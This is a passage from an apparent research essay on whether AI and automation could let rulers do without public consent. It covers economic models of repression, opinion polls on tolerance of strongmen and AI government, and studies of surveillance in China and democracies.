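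The result changes if the government can also redistribute income or repress the workers. As automation widens the gap between wages and the owners' income, preventing revolt takes more redistribution, whereas repression costs a fixed share of output in the model. Repression therefore becomes cheaper than redistribution as the economy accumulates machines. Once the government relies on repression, wages no longer affect the owners' safety, so the owners automate even more. The exceptions are economies where capital is scarce, repression is very expensive, or the threat of revolt is so weak that a little redistribution is enough. In a version that begins with a democracy, the owners eventually support a coup against it.

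The model depends heavily on the assumption that repression does not get more expensive as more people lose their jobs. It also treats the owners as a single group that the state serves. Acemoglu and his co-authors cite examples of both repression and compensation. Mexico repressed miners who feared displacement, while the US authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate miners. The American miners could cut off much of the country's fuel, which fits the model, but elected governments also had other reasons to settle.

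### Can a ruler get that far?

Companies and governments have to build these systems while people can still refuse to help. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' include only feedback that makes things worse, as if the public would not react. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, the Swing Riots against threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly for rules on AI. AI often threatens skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organize. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union protects workers more strongly and China's Communist Party has more control over both the technology and the debate about it. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts that voters shut out of a booming economy "may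 well stop the boom from arriving at all".

This objection is persuasive against a smooth slide, but it does not show that the public would win. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent thousands of troops, and the machines stayed in use. Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had little lasting direct effect. He also expects people whose jobs depend on the AI industry to defend it, so the public may split. And if each step is legal and comes from their own party, many people may not resist until late.

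AI projects also depend on suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Data centres also need electricity and local permission. A ruler who controls only one country cannot easily replace all of these. Forethought wants governments to preserve such dependence by, for example, buying military AI from several companies. But depending on a few suppliers is different from depending on the public, because a government can bargain with or threaten two companies far more easily than it can win over millions of citizens.

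In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that AI cannot give a ruler the foresight that many people fear. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and correctly classifies 99 percent of both the threats and the innocent. It will probably flag all ten threats, but also about 10,000 innocent people. The authorities can make the system less sensitive and miss more real opponents, or have officials check each case and lose much of the speed they wanted. People also learn to avoid whatever the system looks for, and local officials manipulate the data to please their superiors.

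Anastasopoulos and Lian think that much of the power of such systems is a "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. People censor themselves because they believe the state sees everything, and they may stop once they see the system fail. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can still help autocrats recognize people already on file, filter predictable content and sort leads for human investigators.

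Their arithmetic is right for a single test. A second test with the same accuracy would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100 if its mistakes were independent of the first test's, although systems trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. A bigger problem is that the argument assumes the ruler needs the innocent people whom false alarms anger. A ruler who did not need them could detain all 10,000. Anastasopoulos and Lian are probably right that better AI cannot remove the errors, but AI that replaced workers and soldiers could make the errors much less harmful to the ruler.

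Predicting dissent is also only part of control. In January 2026, Iran's cameras did not prevent millions from protesting. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived through extreme violence, which may have killed more than 30,000 people. Because the regime still needed men willing to shoot, automated force seems a greater danger to the public's bargaining power than automated prediction, and the limits argument barely covers it.

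### Would a ruler still need anyone?

Other objections apply even if the transition succeeds. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, the political scientist José Kaire (2026) says that dictators who face strong elites have to keep party officials and officers satisfied or risk a coup. He suspects that China's AI companies may become an alternative base of support for Xi Jinping, which would give Xi more freedom from the established elites. On this account, a ruler with AI would still depend on others, though on different people. Forethought argues that a ruler with sufficiently advanced AI could eventually replace even his closest allies. He would have to trust the machines completely, though, and Hadshar grants that would-be rulers may hesitate to use AI that might turn on them.

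The owners of AI might also need customers. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, examines whether automation could hurt the owners of capital as well as workers by undermining mass consumption. If it could, the owners would have a selfish reason to keep ordinary people's incomes up. But Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that mostly serves AI operations, such as building more computing infrastructure, and its owners would have little need for ordinary customers. Customers with no other income would also be spending money that the owners, or the state, had chosen to give them.

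Rulers and owners may want people's approval even when they do not need it, perhaps because they care about their reputation or want foreign governments to recognize their rule. Hadshar suggests that completely secure rulers would have less reason to torture dissidents or restrict speech, and could afford to make everyone rich. In the small model, suppose the most independent ruler values not being hated at 15. Repression then costs him 7 + 15 = 22, so he makes the concessions, which cost 20. People would be better off under him, but they could not increase that value by organizing, and his successor might set it at zero.

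AI systems could also refuse some unlawful orders in place of people. Forethought recommends training them to obey the law and dividing control of military AI among several officials. Such training could be more reliable than human conscience in clear cases, since an AI system has no career to protect. Refusal matters most in a constitutional crisis, but designing a system for one is harder because the president and a court disagree about what the law is. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) considers giving the public a stake in AI, which would provide economic leverage like the power workers now have to withhold their labour.

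Voters could use their legal power to demand such arrangements and to tax AI companies for their own benefit, perhaps even long after most voters had stopped working. All of these protections work only while the people who control the machines cannot change the rules alone, so voters would need to secure them before losing the ability to refuse.

### Signs that dependence is falling

The most direct measure would be the share of state functions that run without staff who could refuse orders. For tax collection, welfare payments, arrests, military operations and vote counting, researchers could ask how many people must act before an order takes effect, and whether any of them can stop it. If 100 officials must all cooperate, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of refusing an illegal order, the chance that at least one refuses is 87 percent. If only five must cooperate, it is 10 percent.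 Real officials watch one another, as Ermakoff's deputies did, so their decisions are not independent, but a system that needs only five officials still offers fewer opportunities to refuse.

Staff numbers alone could be a misleading measure of this protection. A police force that halves its staff may keep most of the protection if an officer must still approve and make every arrest. Much of it is lost when a welfare agency lets software cut off payments overnight, even if the agency keeps all its staff.

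Another test is whether strikes of the same size cause less and less disruption to ports, hospitals or tax offices, which would mean that workers are losing their leverage. For the economy as a whole, the relevant measures are labour's share of GDP and the share of government revenue that comes from wages and household spending. A lasting fall in both, together with rising revenue from AI companies, would support the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. If both held steady while AI spread through offices and factories, that would count against it, at least for the economy. For the security forces, the strongest evidence would be machines carrying out an order that soldiers or police had refused.

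## Do people want unchecked leaders or government by AI?

A ruler who could manage without the public's consent might still get it from many people. In polls, between about a fifth and a half of people say they would accept some kind of undemocratic rule, depending on the country and the question. With a range that wide, the wording of the questions matters as much as the percentages.

### What the pollsters asked

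In November and December 2025, the polling firm AboutPeople surveyed 5,043 eligible voters online in Greece, France, Sweden, Romania and the United Kingdom. Progressive Lab (2026), the Greek think tank that commissioned the survey, concluded that democracy remains dominant but faces real threats. In March 2026, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 American adults online for The Online Courtroom Project and published the results in *Americans Seek Balance of Power and Accountability in Government* (2026). Latinobarómetro, which has polled Latin America for 30 years, interviewed 19,207 people face to face in 17 countries in May and June, according to Infobae's *El apoyo a la democracia se recupera en América Latina* (2026). In July, INSCOP Research (2026) surveyed 1,100 Romanians by telephone for the news site Informat.ro.

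| Survey | What people said they would accept | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, United States | Authoritarian rule, after reading a description of it | 18% |
| AboutPeople, five European countries | A dictatorship, in certain cases | 22% |
| AboutPeople, five European countries | A capable and effective leader who limits democratic rights and does not answer to citizens | 26% |
| INSCOP, Romania | A less democratic regime, if it ensures more order and stability | 46.3% |
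| Latinobarómetro, 17 countries | A non-democratic government, if it solves the country's problems | 52% |

Majorities turned down the first three offers, with 81 percent of the Americans preferring democratic rule and 69 percent of the Europeans rejecting the effective leader. Romanians split almost evenly, with 47.2 percent preferring democracy even if it brings more conflict and debate. The English wording of the AboutPeople questions comes from the American news outlet Newsmax, and the Latinobarómetro wording comes from CNN Chile's *Ninguna democracia de América Latina está consolidada* (2026).

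The table covers different countries, so wording cannot explain the whole range. But the questions further down the table describe a more attractive deal. The Americans read that authoritarian leaders often serve without a time limit, pick all the judges and control the media, and they read nothing about possible benefits. The Latin Americans considered a government that had already solved their problems. The questions further down are also vaguer about what people would lose, since "less democratic" could mean anything from fewer parliamentary debates to no elections.

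The press report *Nearly half of Romanians would accept authoritarian regime that ensured order, stability* (Dumitrescu, 2026) made the Romanian result sound worse than it was by replacing INSCOP's "less democratic" with "authoritarian". Nobody knows how many Romanians would have accepted a regime described as authoritarian, but it was probably fewer.

Comparisons within a single survey are better evidence about wording, because the same people answer every question. In the Ipsos survey, 33 percent said that President Trump should use executive orders to overturn or change laws passed by Congress if he believes this is in the country's best interest. When the alternative was that he should obey all laws, 17 percent said that he should be able to change laws he sees as improper or unjust. The two powers are nearly identical, so support probably differed because the first question mentioned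 the country's interest and the second mentioned obeying the law.

Support for democracy in INSCOP's Romanian survey also varied with the question. When asked whether democratic control of power or quick decisions mattered more, 60.6 percent chose democratic control and 29.5 percent chose quick decisions. At least 7 percent of the sample must therefore have preferred a less democratic regime in one answer and put democratic control first in the other. Crónica's *Democracia frágil, pero viva en América Latina* (2026) reports a similar gap in Latin America, where 65 percent told Latinobarómetro that democracy is the best system despite its problems, but only 52 percent called it preferable to other forms of government.

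International IDEA's *Slow and steady wins the race?* reports the same tendency in 19 countries, where people were readier to approve of non-democratic leadership when it came with efficiency and progress. It is fair to ask about efficiency because strongmen promise it, but voters get no guarantee that the leader will be capable or that the problems will go away. The higher figures therefore measure how people would respond to a promise they fully believed.

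Ipsos drew its respondents from online panels and other web traffic and weighted them to match the census, which is normal for cheap polls but less reliable than drawing people at random. Before the question about authoritarian rule, respondents had also answered about thirty others, many of which explained what the Constitution requires. Reading so many of these explanations probably made the democratic answer more attractive.

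### How one person can hold both views

*Supporting democracy while tolerating autocracy* (De Simone, Martini and colleagues, 2026) examines surveys from 1996 to 2022 in Belgium, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Norway, Poland and the United Kingdom. On average, more than 90 percent of people called a democratic political system a good way to govern, and more than 20 percent thought well of a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections. Since fewer than 10 percent did not endorse democracy, at least half of those who liked the strong leader must have endorsed it. There was no common decline across the eight countries, but support for a strong leader rose by 17.5 points in Italy, to 33.2 percent.

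The same arithmetic applies to other surveys. If 65 percent of Latin Americans think democracy is the best system and 52 percent would not mind a non-democratic government that solved problems, at least 17 percent hold both views. In the Ipsos survey, 44 percent would let the president suspend due process (the right to a lawyer and a day in court) in at least some circumstances, but only 18 percent favoured authoritarian rule. At least a quarter of the sample therefore did not favour authoritarian rule but would accept a suspension of due process.

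Part of the explanation is that the surveys De Simone and colleagues used ask people to rate each system separately, so nobody has to choose, and some people will agree with almost anything that sounds reasonable. De Simone and colleagues also point out that people may attach their own meaning to "democracy", or may endorse it while favouring arrangements that conflict with it. The Polish majoritarians whom Wunsch and her colleagues described think democracy means doing what most people want, so they would contradict themselves much less than liberals who gave the same answers.

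The best recent evidence for this comes from Latin America, where the AmericasBarometer, a Vanderbilt University survey, covered 25,282 people in 21 countries in 2026. Its director, Noam Lupu, reports in Americas Quarterly's *Support for Democracy—but also Strongmen—Is Rising in Latin America* (2026) that 65 percent of Latin Americans now agree that democracy is better than any other form of government, up six points from 2023. Lupu's team also asked seven questions about core democratic norms, and people's answers had almost no correlation with their support for "democracy".

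Many of these people favour what Lupu calls illiberal majoritarianism, in which an elected president gets things done without obstacles from the opposition, the courts or minority rights. In El Salvador, the Dominican Republic, Honduras and Guatemala, more than 60 percent of citizens are in the upper half of his scale for it. Across the region, such people are more likely than others to say they support democracy. Only in Chile, Argentina and Uruguay does supporting democracy go with supporting its checks. (The headline says that support for strongmen is also rising. Lupu's figures show that it is widespread, but give no earlier level to compare it with.)

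El Salvador is his clearest case. Support for democracy there rose by seven points in three years, while the legislature abolished presidential term limits. Only 8 percent of Salvadorans reported being victims of crime, the lowest rate in the hemisphere, and 83 percent approved of Nayib Bukele. Yet a majority said the country's last authoritarian regime had respected civil liberties more than the present government does. A person too frightened to criticize Bukele is unlikely to have told an interviewer that. The response also suggests that Salvadorans don't support him only because propaganda has hidden what he is doing. Many of them seem to know they have lost civil liberties and to think the safety is worth it.

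Other polls find the same mixture, though the pollsters describe it more gloomily. In July 2025, the pollster Savanta and European Movement International, which campaigns for European integration, classed only 36 percent of people in seven EU countries as consistent supporters of democracy and the other 64 percent as "inconsistent" (Romania Insider, *Survey shows only a third of Romanians strongly support democracy*, 2025). The share classed as consistent depends heavily on how many questions require a democratic answer. If 80 percent give the democratic answer to each of five questions, and their answers are unrelated, only about a third will give it to all five, even if few of the others want a dictator.

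Some people are more likely than others to hold both views, though. De Simone and colleagues found that more educated people were consistently less favourable to strong leaders, with a gap that reached 23 points in Belgium at one time. Age and sex had much less consistent effects. De Simone and colleagues doubt that the education gap exists only because less educated people do not understand what democracy requires. In countries where most politicians have degrees, people without one may feel that parliament does not represent them, and so have less to lose from a leader who ignores it. Their data cannot test this explanation.

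### Would people hand government to an AI?

The most striking figure on the subject, and probably the least reliable, comes from a poll by Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, in which 41 percent of likely U.S. voters aged 18 to 39 said they would give an AI system authority over public policy.

Heartland is a free-market think tank best known for disputing mainstream climate science. It campaigns against powerful government, so an alarming result about young people's willingness to be ruled is useful to it. Rasmussen is reputed to lean Republican, and the polling site 538 dropped it from its averages in 2024. The 41 percent figure could still be right, but this background is a reason to want the same result from somebody else before relying on it.

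The age limit matters more. If voters under 40 make up 30 percent of the electorate and only 15 percent of older voters share the view, the figure for all voters is about 23 percent, close to the share of Europeans who would accept an unaccountable leader.

Earlier surveys suggest that answers about AI are even more sensitive to wording than answers about leaders. In 2019, researchers at IE University in Madrid found that about a quarter of Europeans favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. Two years later, the university asked about reducing the number of members of parliament and giving their seats to an algorithm, and 51 percent of Europeans were in favour. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in two years, and the second question also offered a cut in the number of politicians, which many people would welcome whoever got the seats. Both surveys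 came before ChatGPT, so the respondents were judging something that few of them had ever used.

*Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, 2020) provides more careful evidence, because it reports an academic experiment that varied only who made the decision. In it, 572 people judged EU decisions made by politicians, by an AI system alone, or by politicians and AI together. They thought the existing arrangement, in which politicians decide alone, gave citizens the most say. They saw no difference between politicians alone and politicians with AI in the quality of the process or its results, but they tended to regard an AI that decided alone as illegitimate.

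If that holds for today's systems, people who would reject an AI that governs alone might still accept one that does much of the work of governing while an elected person signs off on it. This is somewhat reassuring about rule by AI, but less so about rule by people who control AI, because a president who runs the tax office and the police through AI could truthfully say that a human is in charge.

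Other recent surveys also suggest that enthusiasm for AI rule is weak. Progressive Lab reports that AboutPeople's respondents saw AI and social media as main threats to democracy. The survey of 11 rich countries described in Social Europe found that majorities in every country supported an independent authority to oversee generative AI. These results make it hard to believe that two-fifths of young voters have thought the matter through and want to be governed by software, though they do not strictly contradict the Heartland figure. Older people and people in other countries may differ from young Americans, and someone could want AI to make policy under a regulator's supervision.

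It is also unclear what those 41 percent want. Some may want an efficient authority that nobody can obstruct, much like the people who want a strong leader. Others may distrust politicians and hope that a machine would be neutral and could not take bribes. This second group sees AI as a check on leaders, and would probably be the first to object if a president or a company owner turned out to be giving the machine its instructions. A pollster could separate the two groups by asking about an AI controlled by the government, one controlled by the company that built it, and one that the courts could overrule. If support collapsed for the first two, leaders who controlled an AI could not count on that support.

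A person's idea of democracy probably matters here too. Lupu's illiberal majoritarians judge a government by its results, so they might accept AI that gets results faster. Someone who values democracy for its limits on power would want to know who could appeal against the system or switch it off. This is a guess from the evidence on leaders, but people who accept AI in government because it works may be no more attached to it than to a president who is popular because wages are rising.

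### How far the answers predict behaviour

Support for strong leaders depends partly on which leader people have in mind. AmericasBarometer surveys measured whether Americans think it is good to have a strong leader "even if the leader bends the rules to get things done." Support was fairly low in both parties in 2021 and 2023, when Joe Biden was president, but more Republicans agreed in the survey taken after Donald Trump returned to office, according to Good Authority's *More Republicans now support "strong leaders" who "bend the rules"* (2026). Republicans who changed their answers probably did so because they no longer pictured a Democrat bending the rules, not because their philosophy of government had changed.

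Something similar may be happening to the word "democracy". Infobae reports that support for it rose by 10 points in Colombia, 9 in Peru and 6 in Honduras after voters there replaced their governments. People whose side has just won may feel better about the system, or the result may have reminded them that elections can remove a government they dislike. Support is 63 percent in Chile and also in Venezuela, which Latinobarómetro classes as a dictatorship, so wanting democracy is evidently not enough to get it.

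An alarming trend in one group can also be absent from the population as a whole. Researchers at UC Davis have surveyed a nationally representative group of Americans every year since 2022, with 8,248 respondents in 2025. Authoritarian views were common, but became slightly less so over the four waves. The Pell Center (2026), a research institute in Rhode Island, polled 2,034 likely voters in May 2026 and found generally low support for specific violations such as ignoring court decisions or censoring the media. Support was higher among those who scored high on authoritarianism. Questions about particular acts are probably more useful than questions about "democracy", because people know more precisely what they are approving.

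People's reasons for supporting democracy may matter too. Lupu's team asked people in 14 countries to compare their democracy with the dictatorship before it. Those who thought democracy protected freedoms better were more likely to reject censorship, one-party rule and presidents who override the courts. Those who thought it produced better economic growth were barely more likely than others to reject these. Lupu concludes that support based on growth is fragile, and that much of the recent rise in support is based on growth. That is plausible, but he compared different people at one time. To show that such support is fragile, researchers would have to follow the same people into a recession.

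Another of his questions is relevant to a future in which the owners of AI could afford to pay everyone. He asked people to choose between a system that guarantees fair elections and one that guarantees an income and basic services. Only 46 percent of Americans and 35 percent of Canadians chose elections, compared with 84 percent of Haitians. Haiti has gone most of the past decade without a national election, while Americans and Canadians have never had to do without them, so people may be choosing whatever they miss most. Canadians who chose the income may also find it hard to imagine that elections would really stop. But majorities of both Democrats and Republicans chose the income, which is worrying because it suggests that neither party's voters could be relied on to refuse unchecked rule if it kept them comfortable.

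Even with an accurate figure, a leader would not know how much he could get away with, because that also depends on how the voters who would accept him are spread across parties. Suppose 26 percent of voters would accept a leader who limits rights. If they are scattered across all the parties, no party can win by appealing to them alone. If they all support one party that has 40 percent of the vote, they make up 65 percent of its supporters and can choose its candidate. In practice, such voters do cluster somewhat. In Romania, supporters of the nationalist party AUR were more likely than average to prefer the less democratic regime.

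It also matters whether the people who are open to strong leaders vote. In the surveys that De Simone and colleagues used, people with less education are the most open to such leaders, and in many democracies they are also less likely to vote. A survey of all adults could therefore overstate their influence at an ordinary election and understate it when a leader mobilizes them, as parties did in some of the crises that Bermeo studied.

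Polls are just as likely to understate support for unchecked leaders. In candidate-choice experiments, most people kept voting for their own party's candidate after he took a position they had called undemocratic. The 69 percent of Europeans who reject an unaccountable leader in the abstract must include many who would find reasons to keep one from their own party. A leader who wants to weaken the courts needs their votes more than those of the 26 percent, and the question about strong leaders hardly measures whether they would vote for him.

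Researchers could get better data by following the same people through a real removal of checks. They would record people's views on particular acts, such as ignoring a court or postponing an election, before any leader had proposed them. When a leader did one of these things, they would interview the same people again and compare their answers with official records of whether they voted and their own accounts of how they voted. The surveys would be worth taking seriously as warnings if people's earlier answers predicted who stopped supporting the leader, but they would measure little more than mood if party alone predicted it.

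A government agency could test public trust in AI decisions more fairly than any poll. It could let software decide half of its benefit claims, chosen at random, and offer every claimant a free review by an official. The share who asked for a review, especially after winning their claim, would show how far people trusted the software when their own benefits were at stake. The agency could then make the review slow or charge a small fee for it, to see how many people would give up the human check to save time or money.

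## Do people accept surveillance once it is in use?

Surveillance is the nearest thing to AI-based state power that large numbers of people have lived with. In many cities, software already recognizes faces or number plates for the police. AI governments do not exist, so people polled about them have to imagine one. China has taken surveillance furthest, and much of the research comes from there.

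### What the Chinese public approved of

In 2014 China's government published a plan for a "social credit system" that would reward people and companies for trustworthy behaviour and punish them for untrustworthy behaviour. According to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System*, 43 city governments had pilot schemes by 2018, and most local schemes mainly shared data between offices and made little use of advanced algorithms. The plan did not produce the single national score described in Western headlines, but someone on a city's blacklist could still lose access to trains, hotels, good schools, government jobs or loans. Technology companies ran their own schemes, of which Sesame Credit was the most popular.

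In early 2018 Genia Kostka, a political scientist in Berlin, surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users aged 14 to 65. MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular* reports that 80 percent approved of social credit systems, 19 percent were neutral and 1 percent disapproved. Older, wealthier, better-educated and urban people approved most. Kostka had expected educated city-dwellers to worry more about their freedom, but they also had the most to gain, since a good score let them rent things without a deposit, check in to hotels faster and borrow on better terms. Many people also hoped the systems would expose dishonest companies, in a country with frequent food scandals and online fraud. Seventy-two percent said a company's rating had influenced what they bought.

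However, most of these people were not judging a government system from experience. More than 80 percent used a commercial scheme, which was more like a loyalty card than a police file, while only 7 percent knew they belonged to a government one. Even among residents of cities with a government pilot, only 11 percent knew they were part of it.

Fear might also explain why so few disapproved. In Good Authority, the researchers wrote that in-depth interviews had produced similar views, which made them confident that respondents were not hiding their opinions. The interviews are weak evidence of this, because there were only 15 and a person who is afraid to criticize the government in a survey may be just as afraid in an interview. Half of the respondents approved strongly, which is better evidence that they were sincere, because a cautious person could have approved mildly or stayed neutral.

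Some acceptance also seems to reflect resignation. In *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?*, an article for the German political foundation FES, Kostka reported that most respondents thought the intelligence services could access their data anyway. Someone who believes this has little reason to forgo a scheme's discounts to protect their privacy.

There is evidence against the common explanation that Chinese people accept surveillance because they care less about privacy. *Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) cites a survey of 6,100 Chinese people in which 83 percent wanted more control over their data and 75 percent wanted the option of a traditional identity check instead of facial recognition. MERICS's *What do young Chinese think about social credit* (2020) notes that Western discussions often take this lack of concern for granted,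 and that it is hard to get an objective view.

SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* summarizes research by Chuncheng Liu, who found that members of the Communist Party and others with closer ties to the state were less likely to support social credit surveillance and punishments. This may be because many of them face extra scrutiny and lack the power to avoid it. They may also know more about how officials use blacklists.

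### Telling people what the system can do

*Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) tested how much support for these systems depends on what people know about them. In 2019 the team surveyed 750 students at three elite Chinese universities. One group read that the system could punish a drunk driver who had caused an accident. Another read that it could punish a citizen who had criticized the government. A third group read about both uses, and a control group read about neither. The systems of at least ten local governments did include rules for punishing petitioners and protesters.

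Average support was about 7.5 out of 10. Learning about the political use lowered it by 12 percent, which would take it to about 6.6. Reading about the drunk driver did not raise support, presumably because the students had already heard about that side of the system. Of the 646 reports on social credit that the team examined from China's three most important state media outlets, only 2.8 percent were at all negative, and just one had a sentence that touched on political repression. Learning about the political use lowered support more among students who relied entirely on state media, probably because it surprised them more.

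People who approve of a system for punishing fraudsters, without knowing that it is also used against critics, have not consented to that use, even if they would have approved anyway. But ignorance seems to explain only part of the support, because the informed students still rated the system well above the midpoint of the scale.

The real drop may have been larger. Some students may have hidden their change of mind because they had just read that the system punishes critics of the government. They also read about only one punishment, of a stranger, and the same news about a friend would probably have affected them more.

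Support for surveillance also depends on what kind of behaviour is monitored. In *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system*, Xu (a different Xu), Krueger and colleagues (2025) gave 1,600 people in China either a Western or a Chinese description of the system. The Western description lowered support, but only when people learned that the system monitored social behaviour. A government that begins by monitoring debts and fraud can therefore expect little objection, and it may already have the data and the habit of using them when it starts monitoring political behaviour.

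### What facial recognition does to protest

Opinion surveys cannot show whether surveillance changes what people do. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines this using news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in Chinese prefectures between 2014 and 2020. It matches these with government purchasing records, including 28,023 contracts between security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition AI.

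Security agencies bought more of the technology after unrest. When the number of unrest events rose by about 18 in one quarter, agencies signed roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next, compared with an average of 1.7. This might have been because cities with fast-growing economies had both more protests and more money for police technology. To check, Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis using only changes in unrest that they could trace to the weather, which affects how easily people can gather on days when protests are breaking out elsewhere. They found an effect at least as large.

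It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually brings more unrest, and compared its effect in prefectures with more and less facial recognition. Where security agencies had an average stock of the technology, an increase of one standard deviation in such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, unrest rose by 0.69, about a quarter less. The effect of the weather fell by at least half where police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made no difference.

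The prefectures chose how much to buy, so other forms of repression that came with the purchases may explain part of the effect. The estimate is also only borderline significant in some versions of the analysis. But similar AI in hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect on unrest, which counts against the idea that places with more of the technology were simply better run. The most likely explanations are that people feared being identified or that the police had already stopped the organizers. Under Granovetter's threshold model, either could stop a protest without changing anyone's opinion of the government.

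Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after buying the technology, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small, early example of a state needing fewer police on the street.

The purchases also helped the companies. Beraja and colleagues followed firms that won their first security contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years, these firms were producing about 49 percent more software, including products for commercial customers, and were three times as likely to start exporting. Other firms did not visibly suffer. Protest in one Chinese city can therefore help pay for software that police later use in another country. Beraja and colleagues claim that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, but not that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

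Surveillance may work differently where the government controls less information. In Nandong's model, from *State surveillance and collective dissent*, surveillance can frighten citizens because they expect a better-informed government to repress more. But if citizens have access to public information, surveillance can also encourage them to coordinate and protest. So the decline in Chinese unrest may be a poor guide to the effect of the same cameras in a country with a free press.

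### Cheaper than welfare

A government that can find its opponents may have less reason to please everyone else. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that dictators usually cannot distinguish the few people who would organize a protest from the many who would only join one, so they spend money on welfare and public services to keep the many from protesting. Once surveillance identifies the organizers, arresting them becomes cheaper than this spending.

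Suppose a ruler can prevent a protest by spending 100 on welfare. He could instead spend 20 on tracking and detaining the organizers, but he finds them with probability q, and if he fails, the protest costs him 200. The expected cost of repression is then 20 + 200(1 − q), which is less than 100 when q is above 0.6. If q is 0.5, he pays for the welfare. If better surveillance raises q to 0.9, repression costs 40, so he cuts the welfare and arrests the organizers. Everyone who received the welfare loses it, including people who never thought of protesting.

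Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national surveillance programme that began before modern facial recognition. Its first phase linked population databases with identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a known petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later.

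Counties in the early group later spent between 3.6 and 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts than the others. The higher figure assumes that spending in the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel paths, and the lower one allows for the possibility that counties already spending more on security adopted surveillance sooner. Neither figure includes the cost of the surveillance system itself, because the central government paid for most of it. In the second phase, from 2008 on, the project added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts, and arrests of political activists rose. Xu also found that surveillance reduced welfare, investment in agriculture and other public goods, as the theory predicts.

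The evidence has gaps. The spending data end in 2007, only two years after the first systems were complete, and police budgets also pay for ordinary crime-fighting. The lists of political prisoners come largely from human rights groups and are incomplete, though Xu compared changes within each county, so permanent differences in reporting between counties matter less.

If Xu is right, surveillance also harms people whom the police never visit. They would experience the harm as a smaller allowance or the lack of a bed in a welfare home, and might never connect it with the cameras, so they could sincerely approve of a system that was making them worse off.

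### Faces and number plates in democracies

In August and September 2019, Kostka and colleagues asked people in four countries about facial recognition. The results cover 6,099 internet users who had heard of the technology.

| | China | UK | US | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept facial recognition in general | 67% | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| Oppose it in general | 9% | 22% | 25% | 31% |
| Accept its use by government | 51% | 42% | 37% | 38% |
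| Accept private companies as the provider | 17% | 20% | 30% | 15% |

Acceptance among Chinese respondents fell by 16 points when the question specified government use. More than 78 percent of them used facial recognition on their phones, so many probably thought first of unlocking a screen. Those who expected the technology to increase surveillance accepted it less, which fits the experiment with the students. About half the respondents in each country accepted its use by governments and companies in partnership, but few accepted its use by companies alone. Kostka and colleagues suspect that many people do not realize how often private companies supply the state's systems.

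In one survey, living among public cameras did not seem to make people more accepting of them. In China, Britain and the United States, people who encountered facial recognition more often in public were no more accepting of it than others, and in Germany they were less accepting. People in China and the United States who often used it privately were more accepting, but a single survey cannot show whether use changed their minds or whether people who liked the technology used it more.

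Acceptance of surveillance also varies with its purpose and between racial groups. In a British poll cited by Kostka and colleagues, 49 percent supported police use of facial recognition with suitable safeguards, but 61 percent opposed its use on public transport and 67 percent opposed it in schools. A Pew Research Center survey found that about 60 percent of white Americans trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly, compared with 43 percent of Black Americans. Similarly, during the pandemic, disadvantaged racial groups were less willing to give up civil liberties.

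Purposes can change after people have accepted a system. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, studied six systems:

| System | Where | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Read number plates for neighbourhoods, businesses and police |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for suspects in the street |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Looks for welfare fraud |
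| Lavender | Israel | Identifies suspected militants for the army |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Combines police data to flag supposed threats |
| Sfera | Moscow | Takes metro fares by recognizing faces |

The Moscow system is the clearest example of surveillance being turned to a new purpose. According to *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026), police used it to find people who had joined earlier protests and arrest them before the next one, which passengers did not agree to by looking into a camera to pay a fare. Four of the six systems followed a security crisis, when voters may be more willing to give up checks on power in exchange for protection. Four began with private companies or public-private partnerships, and Sania and colleagues could learn more about the technical design of the Xinjiang platform than about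 Flock's. They chose systems with enough public information to study, so the six may not be typical.

Several American communities turned against Flock cameras in 2025 after reports that police had searched the network on behalf of immigration authorities. Austin let its programme lapse that June after residents objected. Evanston, Illinois, switched its cameras off in August, when a state audit found that federal border agents had gained access to Illinois data. Denver's council unanimously rejected a contract extension, but the mayor kept the cameras running without its approval. Most communities that had the cameras kept them, and council meetings attract people with strong opinions, so these cases do not measure what the average resident thought. But they suggest that people who tolerate cameras for catching car thieves may object to a new use if they hear about it and can complain to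 a council.

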